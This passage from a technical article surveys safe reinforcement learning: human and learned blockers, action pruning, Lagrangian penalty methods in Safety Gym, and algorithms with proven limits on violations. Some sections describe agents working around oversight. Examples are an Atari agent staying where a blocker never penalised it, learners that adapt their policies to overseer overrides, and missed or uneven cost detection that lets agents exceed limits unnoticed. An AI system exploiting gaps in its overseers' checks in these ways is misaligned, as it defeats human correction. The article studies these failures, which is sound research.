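Penalties during the first stage can also make examples harder to collect. In Space Invaders, the overseer blocked an agent from shooting the left barrier, and the agent then stayed to the left of that barrier, where it was safe from penalties. Waiting for it to move under the other barriers would have taken an estimated 70 hours. The researchers solved this by starting some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right, which is easy to arrange in a game but often impossible in the real world.

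Training a classifier still saves most of the labour in a simple game. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) report in *Trial without Error*, a shorter version of the paper, that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took four hours. They estimate that a person would have needed 125 hours to oversee all five million frames of training. At 10,000 frames an hour, that would take 500 hours, unless they counted only every fourth frame because the agent chose a new action once every four frames.

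For harder environments, Saunders and colleagues suggest calling the person back when the agent approaches an unfamiliar situation. The system that decides when to call must not miss any new danger, so it has the same problem as the Blocker. Human reaction speed is another limit, and Saunders says in the interview that even the safety driver of a self-driving car can struggle to notice a problem and intervene in time.

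### Removing actions without removing the best one

Earlier work had examined when an overseer can rule out actions and still leave the agent able to do the task well. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, studied action pruning, in which a program sits between the agent and its environment. If the agent chooses a forbidden action, the program blocks it and returns the same state with a low reward, and the agent chooses again. The method works with any learning algorithm, because the program only needs access to the agent's inputs and outputs.

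Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and let Q_H(s, a) be the overseer's estimate of it. Suppose the estimate is never off by more than β, and the overseer removes every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate in that state. This never removes an optimal action because, at worst, the overseer underestimates the optimal action by β and overestimates another by β, which leaves the optimal action's estimate 2β below the highest. The remaining actions are at most 4β worse than the optimal one, because the threshold allows a gap of 2β and each of the two estimates can be off by β.

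For example, if β is 5 and the overseer estimates three actions at 100, 92 and 85, the rule removes only the third.

Abel and colleagues state the 4β limit for the agent's whole policy but prove it only for a single action followed by optimal play. An agent that makes the largest permitted mistake at every step can lose up to 4β/(1 − γ), which is 400β when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

The rule also does little to prevent tempting violations, because it removes only actions that earn a low return. A violation that earns more than any compliant action is optimal, so the rule allows it. To block it, an overseer needs a separate criterion and must accept the loss of G.

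Abel and colleagues tested pruning in Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, where they added a large negative reward for moving the paddle too fast. A program stood in for the human overseer. After 400,000 actions, an agent that received only the negative reward performed almost as well as one that the program had blocked from speeding. Over all of training, however, the penalty-only agent's total return was about five times worse because it was penalised for speeding while it learned.

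Two newer studies indicate that the effect of blocking on performance depends on which actions are blocked. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) reports that ruling out actions improved performance mainly early in learning, while overly strict rules kept agents from learning the optimal policy. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that learns the optimal policy with a perfect safety filter, and keeps the filter afterwards, earns as much reward in the long run as the best safe policy. The filter changes an action only if it could take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can avoid failure forever. Unlike last-moment blocking, this filter also covers dangers that an overseer has to anticipate well in advance.

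### What an agent learns when its actions are overridden

When a Blocker overrides an agent's action, the agent sees the result of a different action from the one it chose. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) models this with a modified-action Markov decision process, which adds a function P_A(a | π, s) to the standard model. The function gives the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the agent has policy π. Without overrides, it equals π(a | s), the probability that the agent chooses a. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can also describe an overseer who examines the policy before allowing the agent to act.

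In an ordinary environment, the common learning objectives all lead to an optimal policy. With overrides, they lead to different ones:

- Q-learning updates its estimate for the action that took effect and assumes that the agent will be free to take the best action at the next step. It therefore converges to the policy that would be optimal if nobody overrode anything.
- Sarsa, a related algorithm, bases its update on the agent's next action. If this is the action the policy proposes, Sarsa ignores overrides too. If it is the action that takes effect, Sarsa takes future overrides into account but ignores the one that affects the current choice.
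- Evolution strategies, which compare whole policies by the total reward they earn, take every override into account.

An algorithm that adapts to overrides has an incentive to prefer policies that lose less reward to them, though these policies don't necessarily commit fewer violations. Algorithms that ignore overrides have no such incentive. Experiments in three small environments agreed with this analysis. In one, Q-learning earned less reward than the algorithms that adapted, but Langlois and Everitt consider it arguably preferable because its behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the overseer. Ignoring a loss of control can also be harmful, as in another environment where Q-learning accepted a small reward that made its later moves partly random.

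The proof that Q-learning converges requires every action to take effect infinitely often in every state. A Blocker that never fails stops forbidden actions from ever taking effect, so the agent may never learn how bad they are. HIRL therefore records a penalty against the proposed action, which also leads the agent to learn that the block is a consequence of its own choice. Langlois and Everitt point out that even Q-learning adapts to an intervention when the training data contains the action the agent proposed, before modification.

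### Learned and computed blockers since 2017

An agent can come to depend heavily on its blocker. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated robots with a filter that makes the smallest correction needed to prevent a collision. When they removed the filter from agents trained with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, the agents collided in 98% of episodes.

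The paper gives two reasons. The filter turns many different proposed actions into the same safe action, so the algorithm gives dangerous proposals credit for the filter's corrections. The filter also keeps the robots away from near-collisions, so the training data contains few examples of how to get out of one.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) addresses the first problem by adding a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed action and the safe one, which discourages the agent from triggering the filter. HIRL had already combined blocking with a penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead recommends training the agent's value estimator on the action that took effect.

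Gadipudi and colleagues follow the second approach and make up for the missing data by generating artificial states close to a collision. They compute the filter's action in each state and train the agent to imitate it. When run without the filter, agents that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes, and at least 93% of them reached their goals in every setting. Agents trained by a rival method, which used the filter and a modified reward, collided in up to 44% of episodes under the same conditions. However, agents trained by Gadipudi and colleagues' method that observed the whole scene still collided in 7% to 8% of episodes in the most crowded setting. The filter also relied on exact positions and known rules of motion, so human labels are still needed where this information is unavailable.

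Another option is to keep the filter permanently, as HIRL does. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots use the same learned filter during and after training, and learn to choose actions that avoid unnecessary corrections. *FAITH* (2026) continues to train its filter alongside the agent, so the filter could forget what it learned earlier. To reduce this risk, *FAITH* keeps earlier unsafe and borderline experiences in the training data.

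Designers who have a model of the environment can compute a shield, a rule that specifies which actions are allowed in each state, without human labels. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model automatically for small gridworlds and removes unsafe actions at every step of training. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles the harder case in which the model must be learned from the agent's own experience. Improving the shield can then require unsafe exploration, because the agent sometimes has to try actions the current shield blocks to find out whether they are safe.

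## Simulated robots with a limit on violations

In the Atari experiments, the developers chose the size of the penalty before training. A designer can instead set a limit on violations and let the training algorithm adjust the penalty until the agent stays within it. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated robot tasks, gives the example of a self-driving car that pays a fine for each collision. The algorithm raises the fine until the car's collision rate is within the limit.

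### The robots and their hazards

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) describes the 18 Safety Gym environments that contain hazards, which combine three robots with three tasks at two levels of difficulty. Point has one control for turning and one for moving forwards or backwards, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. The tasks are to reach a goal area, press a highlighted button, or push a box to a goal area. The environment sets a new goal after each success, so a faster robot collects more reward.

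The obstacles include circles on the floor that the robot should not enter, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects. Their layout changes in every episode, so the robot cannot memorise a safe path. At each step the simulator reports a number, separate from the reward, that is 1 if the robot is doing anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. Each unsafe step therefore counts as one violation.

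Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average of 25 violations per 1,000-step episode, or 2.5% of steps. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, uses the same number. The simulator detects 100% of violations, with no false positives.

### From a limit to a penalty

A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions to the ordinary learning problem. With a single cost, the agent has to find the policy π that solves

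maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ b,

where J_r is the expected return, J_c the expected total cost of an episode and b the limit. (Many papers call the limit d, which stands for the detection rate here.) The limit applies to the average, so it allows an episode with 75 violations if the next two have none.

The Lagrangian method turns this into a problem with a penalty weight λ:

maximise over π the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − b).

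If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and increasing λ can make the expression arbitrarily low. If the policy stays within the limit, the minimum is J_r(π), at λ = 0. The policy with the highest minimum is therefore the one with the highest J_r(π) among those within the limit.

In practice, the algorithm alternates between the agent and the weight. It trains the agent on the reward minus λ times the cost, then moves λ in the direction that lowers the expression. The derivative with respect to λ is −(J_c − b), so a step of size η gives

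λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − b)).

The ICLR blog post *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* derives the same rule and gives code for it. If training settles at the limit, λ roughly equals the reward that one more violation would bring. The agent then commits only the 25 or so violations that earn more than λ.

### Why the weight arrives late and overshoots

Suppose that b is 25, η is 0.05 and λ starts at 0.

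| Batch | λ during the batch | Average violations per episode | λ after the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 15 | 2.0 |

The agent receives no penalty for violations in the first batch. Ray and colleagues used batches of 30 episodes for the Point and Car robots, so at 60 violations per episode, an agent would commit 1,800 violations before the penalty had any effect. By the second batch the agent has improved to 40 violations per episode, but this is still above the limit, so the penalty weight keeps rising. By the third batch the penalty is strong enough to push violations ten below the limit, and the agent gives up reward it could have earned while staying within the limit.

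The weight then falls by only 0.5. Until it reaches zero, λ equals η times the sum of all past differences between cost and limit, so it falls only as the agent offsets earlier excesses by staying below the limit. Four more batches at 15 would bring it to zero. Violations would then carry no penalty again, and the cycle could restart. The agent averages 38 violations per episode over the three batches, although the last batch alone is within the limit.

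*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) calls the delay the dual-lag effect. It also appears in the experiments in *SteinGate* (2026), where agents trained with the Lagrangian method stayed above the limit for sustained periods.

Several recent methods try to correct the delay. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a feedback system, like a heater with a thermostat, and estimates disturbances so that the weight can respond to them. Belouadah and colleagues add an extra weight while the agent is over the limit. This weight grows with the excess but is smaller where a slight change in the policy would change the cost a lot, which reduces overshooting.

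*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) addresses the agent's tendency to drift back over the limit when λ falls. If the agent's preferred action has too high a predicted cost, the method samples similar actions and trains the agent towards one with a lower predicted cost. A second weight controls this extra training and never decreases, so the correction is already strong if the agent crosses the limit again. However, the robot still carries out its original action, even when the predicted cost is too high.

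### What happens when the cost signal misses violations

If the cost signal records only half of the violations, the true cost is 50 when the measured cost is 25. The algorithm then stops raising λ because the measured cost meets the limit. To correct for this, the designer has to lower the limit on measured cost to 12.5, which requires knowing the detection rate. Doubling λ would compensate for a detection rate of 50% if the penalty were fixed, but here the algorithm would lower λ again until the measured cost returned to 25.

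False positives use up part of the allowance. If the agent commits v violations in 1,000 steps, the measured cost is dv + f(1,000 − v). With d = 0.5 and f = 1%, a measured cost of 25 corresponds to about 31 violations, so the false positives partly offset the missed violations. At f = 3%, a robot that never commits a violation has a measured cost of 30. If it can't reduce the false positives, the penalty's weight rises throughout training, and the penalty eventually outweighs the task reward.

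Detection rates can also differ between hazards. If the signal recorded every broken vase but only a tenth of the steps inside the forbidden circles, a robot could spend 250 steps per episode in the circles and still meet the limit. Experiments in Safety Gym cannot show such failures, because its simulator records every violation.

### Return and violations in 2019

Ray and colleagues compared two ordinary algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with Lagrangian versions of both. PPO and TRPO each restrict how far the policy can move in one update. They also tested a fifth algorithm, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which builds the cost limit into TRPO. At every update, CPO looks for the best small policy change predicted to satisfy the limit. It also computes the penalty weight from scratch each time, which in principle avoids the lag in adjusting that weight.

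The table gives averages over all 18 environments, with PPO's result set to 1. The excess is the number of violations per episode above the limit at the end of training. The last column gives the total number of violations during training, including those within the limit.

| Agent | Return | Excess over the limit | Violations per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
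| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian agents removed about 98% of the excess violations, and this reduction was real because the simulator detects every violation. Their return was also about 70% to 76% lower than that of their unconstrained counterparts. The return does not include penalties, so the robots did their tasks much less well. The loss was greatest for Doggo, which learned to walk under ordinary PPO but had zero return under PPO-Lagrangian. A robot that cannot yet walk gets little reward to offset the penalty, which probably discourages it from moving before it has learned how. For the simpler robots, PPO-Lagrangian's return was about 35% of PPO's on Point and 37% on Car.

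CPO kept more of the return, but more than half of the excess violations remained. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors in CPO's predictions, and note that the result contradicts the paper that introduced CPO. They ran each experiment only three times and tuned the algorithms by hand, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, so a robot that exactly met the limit throughout would still commit 250,000 violations. Ray and colleagues add that algorithms of this kind, which discard old experience, have to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

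### Results from 2025 and 2026

According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), researchers now mostly use Safety Gymnasium, a maintained and extended version of the 2019 environments. The next table covers the easier navigation task for Point and Car, again with a limit of 25. The algorithms SAC and TD3 reuse stored experience, and CVPO is a constrained method that solves an optimisation problem at each update.

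| Agent | Source | Point: return | Point: violations per episode | Car: return | Car: violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Belouadah and colleagues | 21.8 | 22.0 | 27.7 | 26.8 |
| CPO | Belouadah and colleagues | 22.6 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 27.4 |
| CSPO | Belouadah and colleagues | 23.8 | 23.7 | 27.1 | 24.0 |
| TD3-Lagrangian | Liu and colleagues | 23.5 | 24.1 | 29.9 | 27.3 |
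| CVPO | Liu and colleagues | 26.8 | 24.9 | 34.3 | 23.5 |
| SAC-SGPC | Liu and colleagues | 25.6 | 12.6 | 31.8 | 13.0 |
| TD3-SGPC | Liu and colleagues | 23.3 | 9.6 | 29.5 | 14.4 |

Of the methods that stayed within the limit, CVPO had the highest return for both robots. SAC-SGPC came within about 5% of CVPO's return on Point and 7% on Car, with roughly half the violations. CVPO's average of 24.9 violations on Point was near the limit, but the standard deviation was 25.3, so some episodes must have gone far over it.

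Neither study includes an unconstrained agent in these comparisons, but Liu and colleagues also tested tighter limits. On the Point task, lowering the limit from 25 to 5 cut TD3-Lagrangian's violations from 24.1 to 4.1 per episode, while its return fell only from 23.5 to 22.7. Most of the violations allowed by the looser limit had added very little to the return. On a one-legged hopping robot with a speed limit, the same algorithm far exceeded its limit of 5 violations per episode, committing 390. SAC-SGPC committed none there and had a slightly higher return.

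Results from different papers are hard to combine. CPO's return on the Point task was 22.6 in Belouadah and colleagues' experiments but 7.1 in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Liu and colleagues stopped training after three million steps and acknowledge that CPO may need more. In *KFCPO* (2025), the new algorithm's return on Point was 125% higher than PPO-Lagrangian's, whereas CSPO's lead was 9%. Such percentages depend heavily on how well the researchers tuned the older method and how long they trained it.

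The scores in the table describe agents at or near the end of training. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies look only at the final policy and so omit violations during learning. Belouadah and colleagues do measure how long agents take to return below the limit. On three simulated walking and running robots, CSPO took about two to seven rounds of training on average, depending on the robot and on how sharply the cost responded to changes in the policy. But their measure of how often agents exceed the limit starts only after the first 30% of training, so it leaves out the period when λ has had the least time to rise. Other methods aim to keep the agent within its limit from the first episode.

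### Choosing a fixed penalty

A fixed penalty applies from the first violation, but the designer has to find the right size. In an experiment from ICLR Blogposts, a simulated robot was trained to run with a limit on motor torque. With a penalty weight of 0.00001, it ran with quick, aggressive movements and tumbled. With a weight of 10 or 100, it obeyed the limit by applying no torque and standing still.

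The right penalty size also varies between tasks and algorithms. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000. Agents kept more than 75% of their unpenalised return at weights up to 30 for Point and 10 for Car, two otherwise similar navigation tasks. For the running robot, the ICLR Blogposts reproduction needed larger weights than the original paper. A weight of 0.1 pushed the reward below zero in the original, while a weight of 1 still left a reward of about 1,500 in the reproduction.

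Sometimes no penalty, large or small, gives a good compromise between performance and safety. SafeLife is a grid game in which patterns of cells live and die by fixed rules, and the agent should complete its task without disturbing patterns that are not part of it. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports results for agents trained with a range of penalties for such side effects. When the task was to remove patterns, penalties below about 0.35 had little effect on performance or safety. Above that, performance dropped quickly, but side effects fell only after the agent had largely stopped doing the task, so both performance and safety were poor at intermediate penalties.

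Agents did worse on the other two SafeLife tasks. In one, they had to create patterns, and their score combined reward, speed and side effects. An agent that did nothing would have scored zero, and every trained agent scored less than that. In the other, agents had to reach an exit and could pass through fragile or robust patterns. The penalty reflected how much damage they did, and larger penalties tended to reduce the damage. But no agent reliably learned to take the robust route, which would have avoided it.

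### A penalty derived from the environment

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) calculate a sufficient penalty instead of searching for one. They consider tasks that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state, and call a policy safe if it minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe state. In their smallest example, the goal is two steps away, an unsafe state is one step away, and each step carries a penalty of 1. Without an extra penalty, the agent does best by entering the unsafe state at once. Going to the goal is better only when the total penalty for entering the unsafe state is more than 2.

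Two properties of the environment determine the penalty in general. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps that any policy needs to reach an end state, among policies that are certain to reach one. The controllability C measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. For each pair of different policies, one finds the state where their chances of ending safely differ most; C is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. If R_MIN and R_MAX are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step, the reward for entering an unsafe state should be just below

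min{R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX) × D / C}.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues call this value the Minmax penalty. Suppose a maze has a reward of 1 for the goal and −0.1 for every other step, a diameter D of 20 and a controllability C of 1. The formula gives (−0.1 − 1) × 20 = −22. If random slips reduced C to 0.5 and left D unchanged, the penalty would be −44. A safer choice would lower the risk by less, so each accident would need a larger penalty. The product (R_MAX − R_MIN) × D is a worst-case estimate of the violation gain G. The formula assumes a detection rate of 100%.

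The definition of C should exclude pairs of policies that are equally safe from every state, such as two routes that both avoid the hazard. As written, it gives C = 0 for such pairs and no usable penalty. The paper also claims that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, which is not true in general. If a goal with a reward of 1 and a hazard are each one step away, and steps have zero reward, the agent chooses the goal even with no penalty, although the formula gives −1. The Minmax penalty is better understood as a cautious upper estimate of the penalty needed.

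Computing C and D directly would require knowing the outcomes of every policy, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues use the agent's own estimates of future reward instead. Their algorithm tracks the lowest and highest estimates so far and uses the difference between them as the penalty. The penalty starts at zero and grows during training, so the agent receives only small penalties for early violations, as it does under the Lagrangian method. The approximation treats C as 1 and relies on further accidents to increase the penalty in environments with more randomness.

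The researchers first tested the learned penalty in a small gridworld with lava, where random moves replaced a quarter of the agent's actions. Among fixed penalties from 0 to 5, small ones led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. They then made Safety Gym's Point task harder by ending the episode at the first collision with a hazard. TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO all kept colliding often, even with the violation limit set to zero for the latter two. TRPO with the learned penalty had a far lower failure rate over ten runs and still learned to complete the task, but its return was lower.

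The comparison may put the Lagrangian agent at a disadvantage. An episode that ends at the first collision has a cost of at most 1, so with η = 0.05 the weight could rise by at most 0.05 per update. In the earlier example, it rose by 1.75 in the first update. A larger step size might have narrowed the gap.

The method applies only when a violation ends the episode, which excludes the original Safety Gym tasks, where a robot can drive through a forbidden circle and continue. It also treats all unsafe states as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that their agents became very risk-averse as a result, and suggest scaling the penalty so that it is smaller for breaking a vase than for hitting a child.

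## Learners with guaranteed limits on violations during training

The Safety Gym robots could exceed their limit early in training, before the penalty weight had grown. Several theorists have designed learners with a proven limit on violations during training as well as after it. Some of these learners try every action and discard those that turn out to be unsafe, which caps the total number of violations. Others start with a policy known to be safe and explore only as much as the limit allows. Both approaches restrict what the agent may do instead of penalising it afterwards.

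### Testing actions and discarding the unsafe ones

Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, study a multi-armed bandit, one of the simplest settings in reinforcement learning. In each round, the agent pulls one of several slot machines, called arms, and sees whether the pull caused damage. A pull doesn't affect later rounds. Each arm has a fixed probability of damage that the agent doesn't know, and an arm is unsafe if this probability exceeds a limit μ set by the designer. Every pull of an unsafe arm counts as a violation, even if it causes no damage, and the agent's exposure is its number of violations.

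If μ is 0, the agent can discard an arm the first time it causes damage. An arm that causes damage on 10% of pulls then lasts ten pulls on average, and the agent never discards a safe arm. If μ is above 0, safe arms also cause some damage, so the agent needs more evidence. Castellano and colleagues adapt Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential probability ratio test. After each pull, the test compares how probable the arm's record would be if its damage probability were μ with how probable it would be at a lower value, μ − ε. (This ε is not the exploration rate in ε-greedy.) The agent discards the arm once the record is 1/α times as probable under μ as under μ − ε. The third parameter, α, is the highest acceptable chance of wrongly discarding an arm whose damage probability is μ − ε or less.

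Suppose μ is 0.10 and ε and α are both 0.05. The ratio starts at 1, and the agent discards the arm when the ratio reaches 20. Each damaging pull multiplies the ratio by 0.10/0.05 = 2, and each harmless pull multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. Five damaging pulls in a row from the start are enough for the agent to discard the arm. About 13 harmless pulls cancel out one damaging pull. The agent never declares an arm safe, so it keeps testing each arm it uses, and it eventually discards every unsafe arm with probability one.

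Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, extend this work and give the same finite-time bound. On average, the test discards an unsafe arm after at most

1 + ln(1/α) / kl pulls, where kl = μ ln(μ/(μ − ε)) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − μ + ε)).

The quantity kl is the average evidence from one pull of an arm whose damage probability is exactly μ. The bound times the number of unsafe arms is an upper limit on the agent's expected exposure, however long training lasts.

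In the example, the formula gives 146 pulls, which is slightly too low because the 2020 proof treats the final pull as an average one. The test can only end on a damaging pull, which usually takes the ratio past the threshold. The error is easiest to see when ε approaches μ, where the formula falls to one pull, although an arm with a 10% damage probability takes ten pulls on average to cause any damage. Replacing the 1 in the formula with ln(μ/(μ − ε))/kl corrects the error and gives 179 pulls, and expected exposure is still finite.

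The next table shows the corrected formula's results for other values of ε and α, with μ at 0.10. The figures in the fourth column hold if the safe arms' damage probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.10.

| ε | α | Maximum average pulls before the test discards an unsafe arm | Share of safe arms with a guarantee | Minimum chance of keeping such an arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 1,271 | 80% | 95% |
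| 0.05 | 0.05 | 179 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 112 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.08 | 0.05 | 55 | 20% | 95% |

Faster detection therefore reduces exposure but discards more safe arms. Simulations in both papers confirm this, using 1,000 arms with damage probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 0.2. With μ at 0.10, about half the arms were unsafe. (The 2020 paper defines μ as the probability of a safe result, so its value there is 0.9.) On average over 16 runs, larger values of ε and α reduced exposure and left fewer safe arms at the end. Exposure stopped growing once the test had discarded all the unsafe arms.

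The test ignores rewards, so it may permanently discard the safe arm with the highest reward. By contrast, an agent that receives a mistaken penalty can still try the action again.

The guarantee also depends on an accurate damage signal. If μ is 0 and the signal records only half of the damage, an unsafe arm lasts twice as long on average before the agent discards it. False positives are worse in this case, because if harmless pulls trigger even occasional false alarms, every arm eventually produces one and the agent discards them all.

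In the earlier example with μ at 0.10, missed damage can make the test fail. If the signal misses half of the damaging pulls, an arm that causes damage on 14% of pulls appears to do so on only 7%. At that rate, the harmless pulls outweigh the damaging ones, and the agent may never discard the arm.

### Actions whose damage comes later

In most tasks, an action also affects what the agent can do next. If a robot drives towards a wall, the collision may become unavoidable several steps before it happens. For such tasks, Castellano and colleagues use an algorithm that keeps a table of every combination of state and action, all presumed safe at first. The algorithm marks an entry as unsafe if the action causes damage or leads to a state where every action is already marked. The marks therefore spread backwards from the collision to the last point where the robot could have avoided it.

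With S states and A actions, the expected number of trials needed to find every unsafe entry is at most

(L + 1) × (SA/ρ) × ln(SA + 1),

where L is the longest delay before damage can appear and ρ is the smallest non-zero transition probability. A hazard that is ten times rarer can thus make the bound ten times larger. Even so, finding unsafe actions generally takes fewer trials than finding the best policy, because the algorithm doesn't have to estimate how much reward each action brings.

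The same method can allow a fixed number of damaging events in an episode. The designers add the remaining allowance to the state, so an action can be safe while the agent has allowance left and unsafe once it has none. This limit applies to every episode, whereas the limit in Safety Gym applied only to the average.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot that moved at constant speed around a square room with an obstacle in the middle. The algorithm first used two million episodes of random driving to learn which moves were unsafe. Each episode ended after 100 steps or at a collision. A Q-learning agent that avoided those moves then learned to drive to a goal, and reached it in all 100 test runs. An ordinary Q-learning agent, which lost 100 points for a collision, reached the goal in 49 of 100 runs after 20,000 episodes of training and in the same number after 50,000.

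This comparison leaves out the stage in which the robot learned which moves were unsafe. That stage took 2 million episodes, 40 times the ordinary agent's 50,000, and the robot had to collide with things to learn. This extra training might be worthwhile if the robot later had many tasks to do in the same room.

### Mixing exploration with a known safe policy

Designers who already have a safe policy, even one that does the task badly, can let the agent follow it in most episodes and explore in the rest. Safe Optimistic Policy Search (S-OPS), which Stradi and colleagues introduced in 2025, calculates how often the agent may explore. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) gives a new analysis of the algorithm.

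Let b be the limit on expected cost per episode and c a known upper bound on the safe policy's cost, with c below b. Before each episode, S-OPS selects a promising exploratory policy and calculates w, the highest expected cost that is consistent with the data so far. If w is within the limit, the agent follows the exploratory policy. Otherwise it does so with probability

(b − c) / (w − c),

and follows the safe policy in the remaining cases.

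Suppose that the limit is 0.10, the safe policy costs 0.05 and the exploratory policy's worst-case cost is 0.60. Exploration may then run in 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, of episodes. The expected cost is 0.09 × 0.60 + 0.91 × 0.05, which is 0.10. If the safe policy costs 0.075 instead, exploration may run in only 0.025/0.525, or about 5%, of episodes. These shares rise as the agent collects data and can rule out the highest costs:

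| Worst-case cost of the exploratory policy | Exploration if the safe policy costs 0.05 | Exploration if the safe policy costs 0.075 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 9% | 5% |
| 0.30 | 20% | 11% |
| 0.20 | 33% | 20% |
| 0.15 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 100% |

With high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, starting with the first, but this expectation averages over the random choice between the two policies. If cost is the probability of a violation and the exploratory policy's true expected cost is 0.60, the one episode in eleven that uses it has a 60% chance of a violation, and such episodes would account for more than half of all violations. A designer who can't accept even one such episode needs a stricter rule.

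The difference b − c is the safety margin. A small margin can reduce reward because the agent spends more time on the safe policy, which may earn little. Theorists measure this loss as regret, the total reward the agent loses during training compared with always following the best policy within the limit. The 2025 analysis of S-OPS gave an upper bound on regret proportional to √T/margin² for small margins, where T is the number of episodes. Zuo and Stradi prove that the main term of the bound grows only with √T/margin, so halving the margin doubles this term, whereas it quadrupled the earlier bound.

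The increase is linear because, for every exploratory episode, the agent runs the safe policy (w − b)/(b − c) times on average. In the example, halving the margin from 0.05 to 0.025 doubles this number from 10 to 20. The earlier proof added up the uncertainty about the exploratory policy's cost over all episodes, then accounted separately for how rarely that policy might run, which brought in the margin a second time. The new proof instead weights each episode's uncertainty by the probability that the exploratory policy runs.

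The designers' safe policy may have a much smaller margin than another policy they haven't found. Zuo and Stradi propose a second algorithm, MA-OPS, that looks for a policy with a larger margin before it tries to improve the reward. It compares an optimistic estimate of the largest possible margin with a cautious estimate of the candidate's margin, and stops searching when the cautious estimate is at least half the optimistic one. During the search, it limits exploration with the same formula as S-OPS.

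Suppose the known safe policy has a cost of 0.075 and the safest possible policy has a cost of 0.02, so their margins are 0.025 and 0.08. MA-OPS finds a policy with a margin of at least 0.04. With a worst-case exploratory cost of 0.60, the agent can explore in at least 7% of episodes instead of 5%. Because the initial margin is small, the search adds a one-off loss, which does not grow with the length of training. Zuo and Stradi also prove that, in some environments, no algorithm with the same safety guarantee can do better by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

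Both algorithms assume the designers know a safe policy and an upper bound on its cost. The number of states must be finite, and the transition probabilities and average costs must stay the same throughout training, although the rewards can change. The agent must also observe the cost of every step. If the cost signal misses half the violations, the true cost can reach twice the limit, as it can with the Lagrangian method.

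### Returning to the safe policy during an episode

S-OPS chooses a policy before each episode and follows it to the end. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), the agent explores until the predicted cost becomes too high, then switches to the safe policy. García and Fernández's helicopter also returned to a safe policy, but only when it reached an unfamiliar state.

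The algorithm, called SOOPER, gets its safe policy from a simulator or recorded data. It learns a model of the environment and estimates how uncertain the model's predictions are. Before each action, it adds the cost so far in the episode to a cautious estimate of the cost still to come, assuming that the agent takes the action and then follows the safe policy. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it switches to the safe policy. For example, if the budget is 10 and the agent has already used 6, then, ignoring discounting, it may take an action with an estimated remaining cost of 3 but not one with an estimated remaining cost of 5.

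The agent improves its exploratory policy by practising in the learned model, where violations do no harm. A practice episode ends when the safe policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the safe policy would earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid the switch when it can earn more by continuing. It also receives a bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain. As data from these situations makes the cost estimates less cautious, the safe policy takes over less often.

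Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Their main assumptions are as follows:

- Random disturbances follow a normal distribution.
- The environment's response, the rewards and the costs change smoothly, and the designers know how quickly they can change.
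- The model's range of uncertainty always includes the true behaviour of the environment.
- The safe policy meets the cost limit in every environment that is consistent with what the designers know at the start.

The agent must also observe costs, because it adds them up during the episode.

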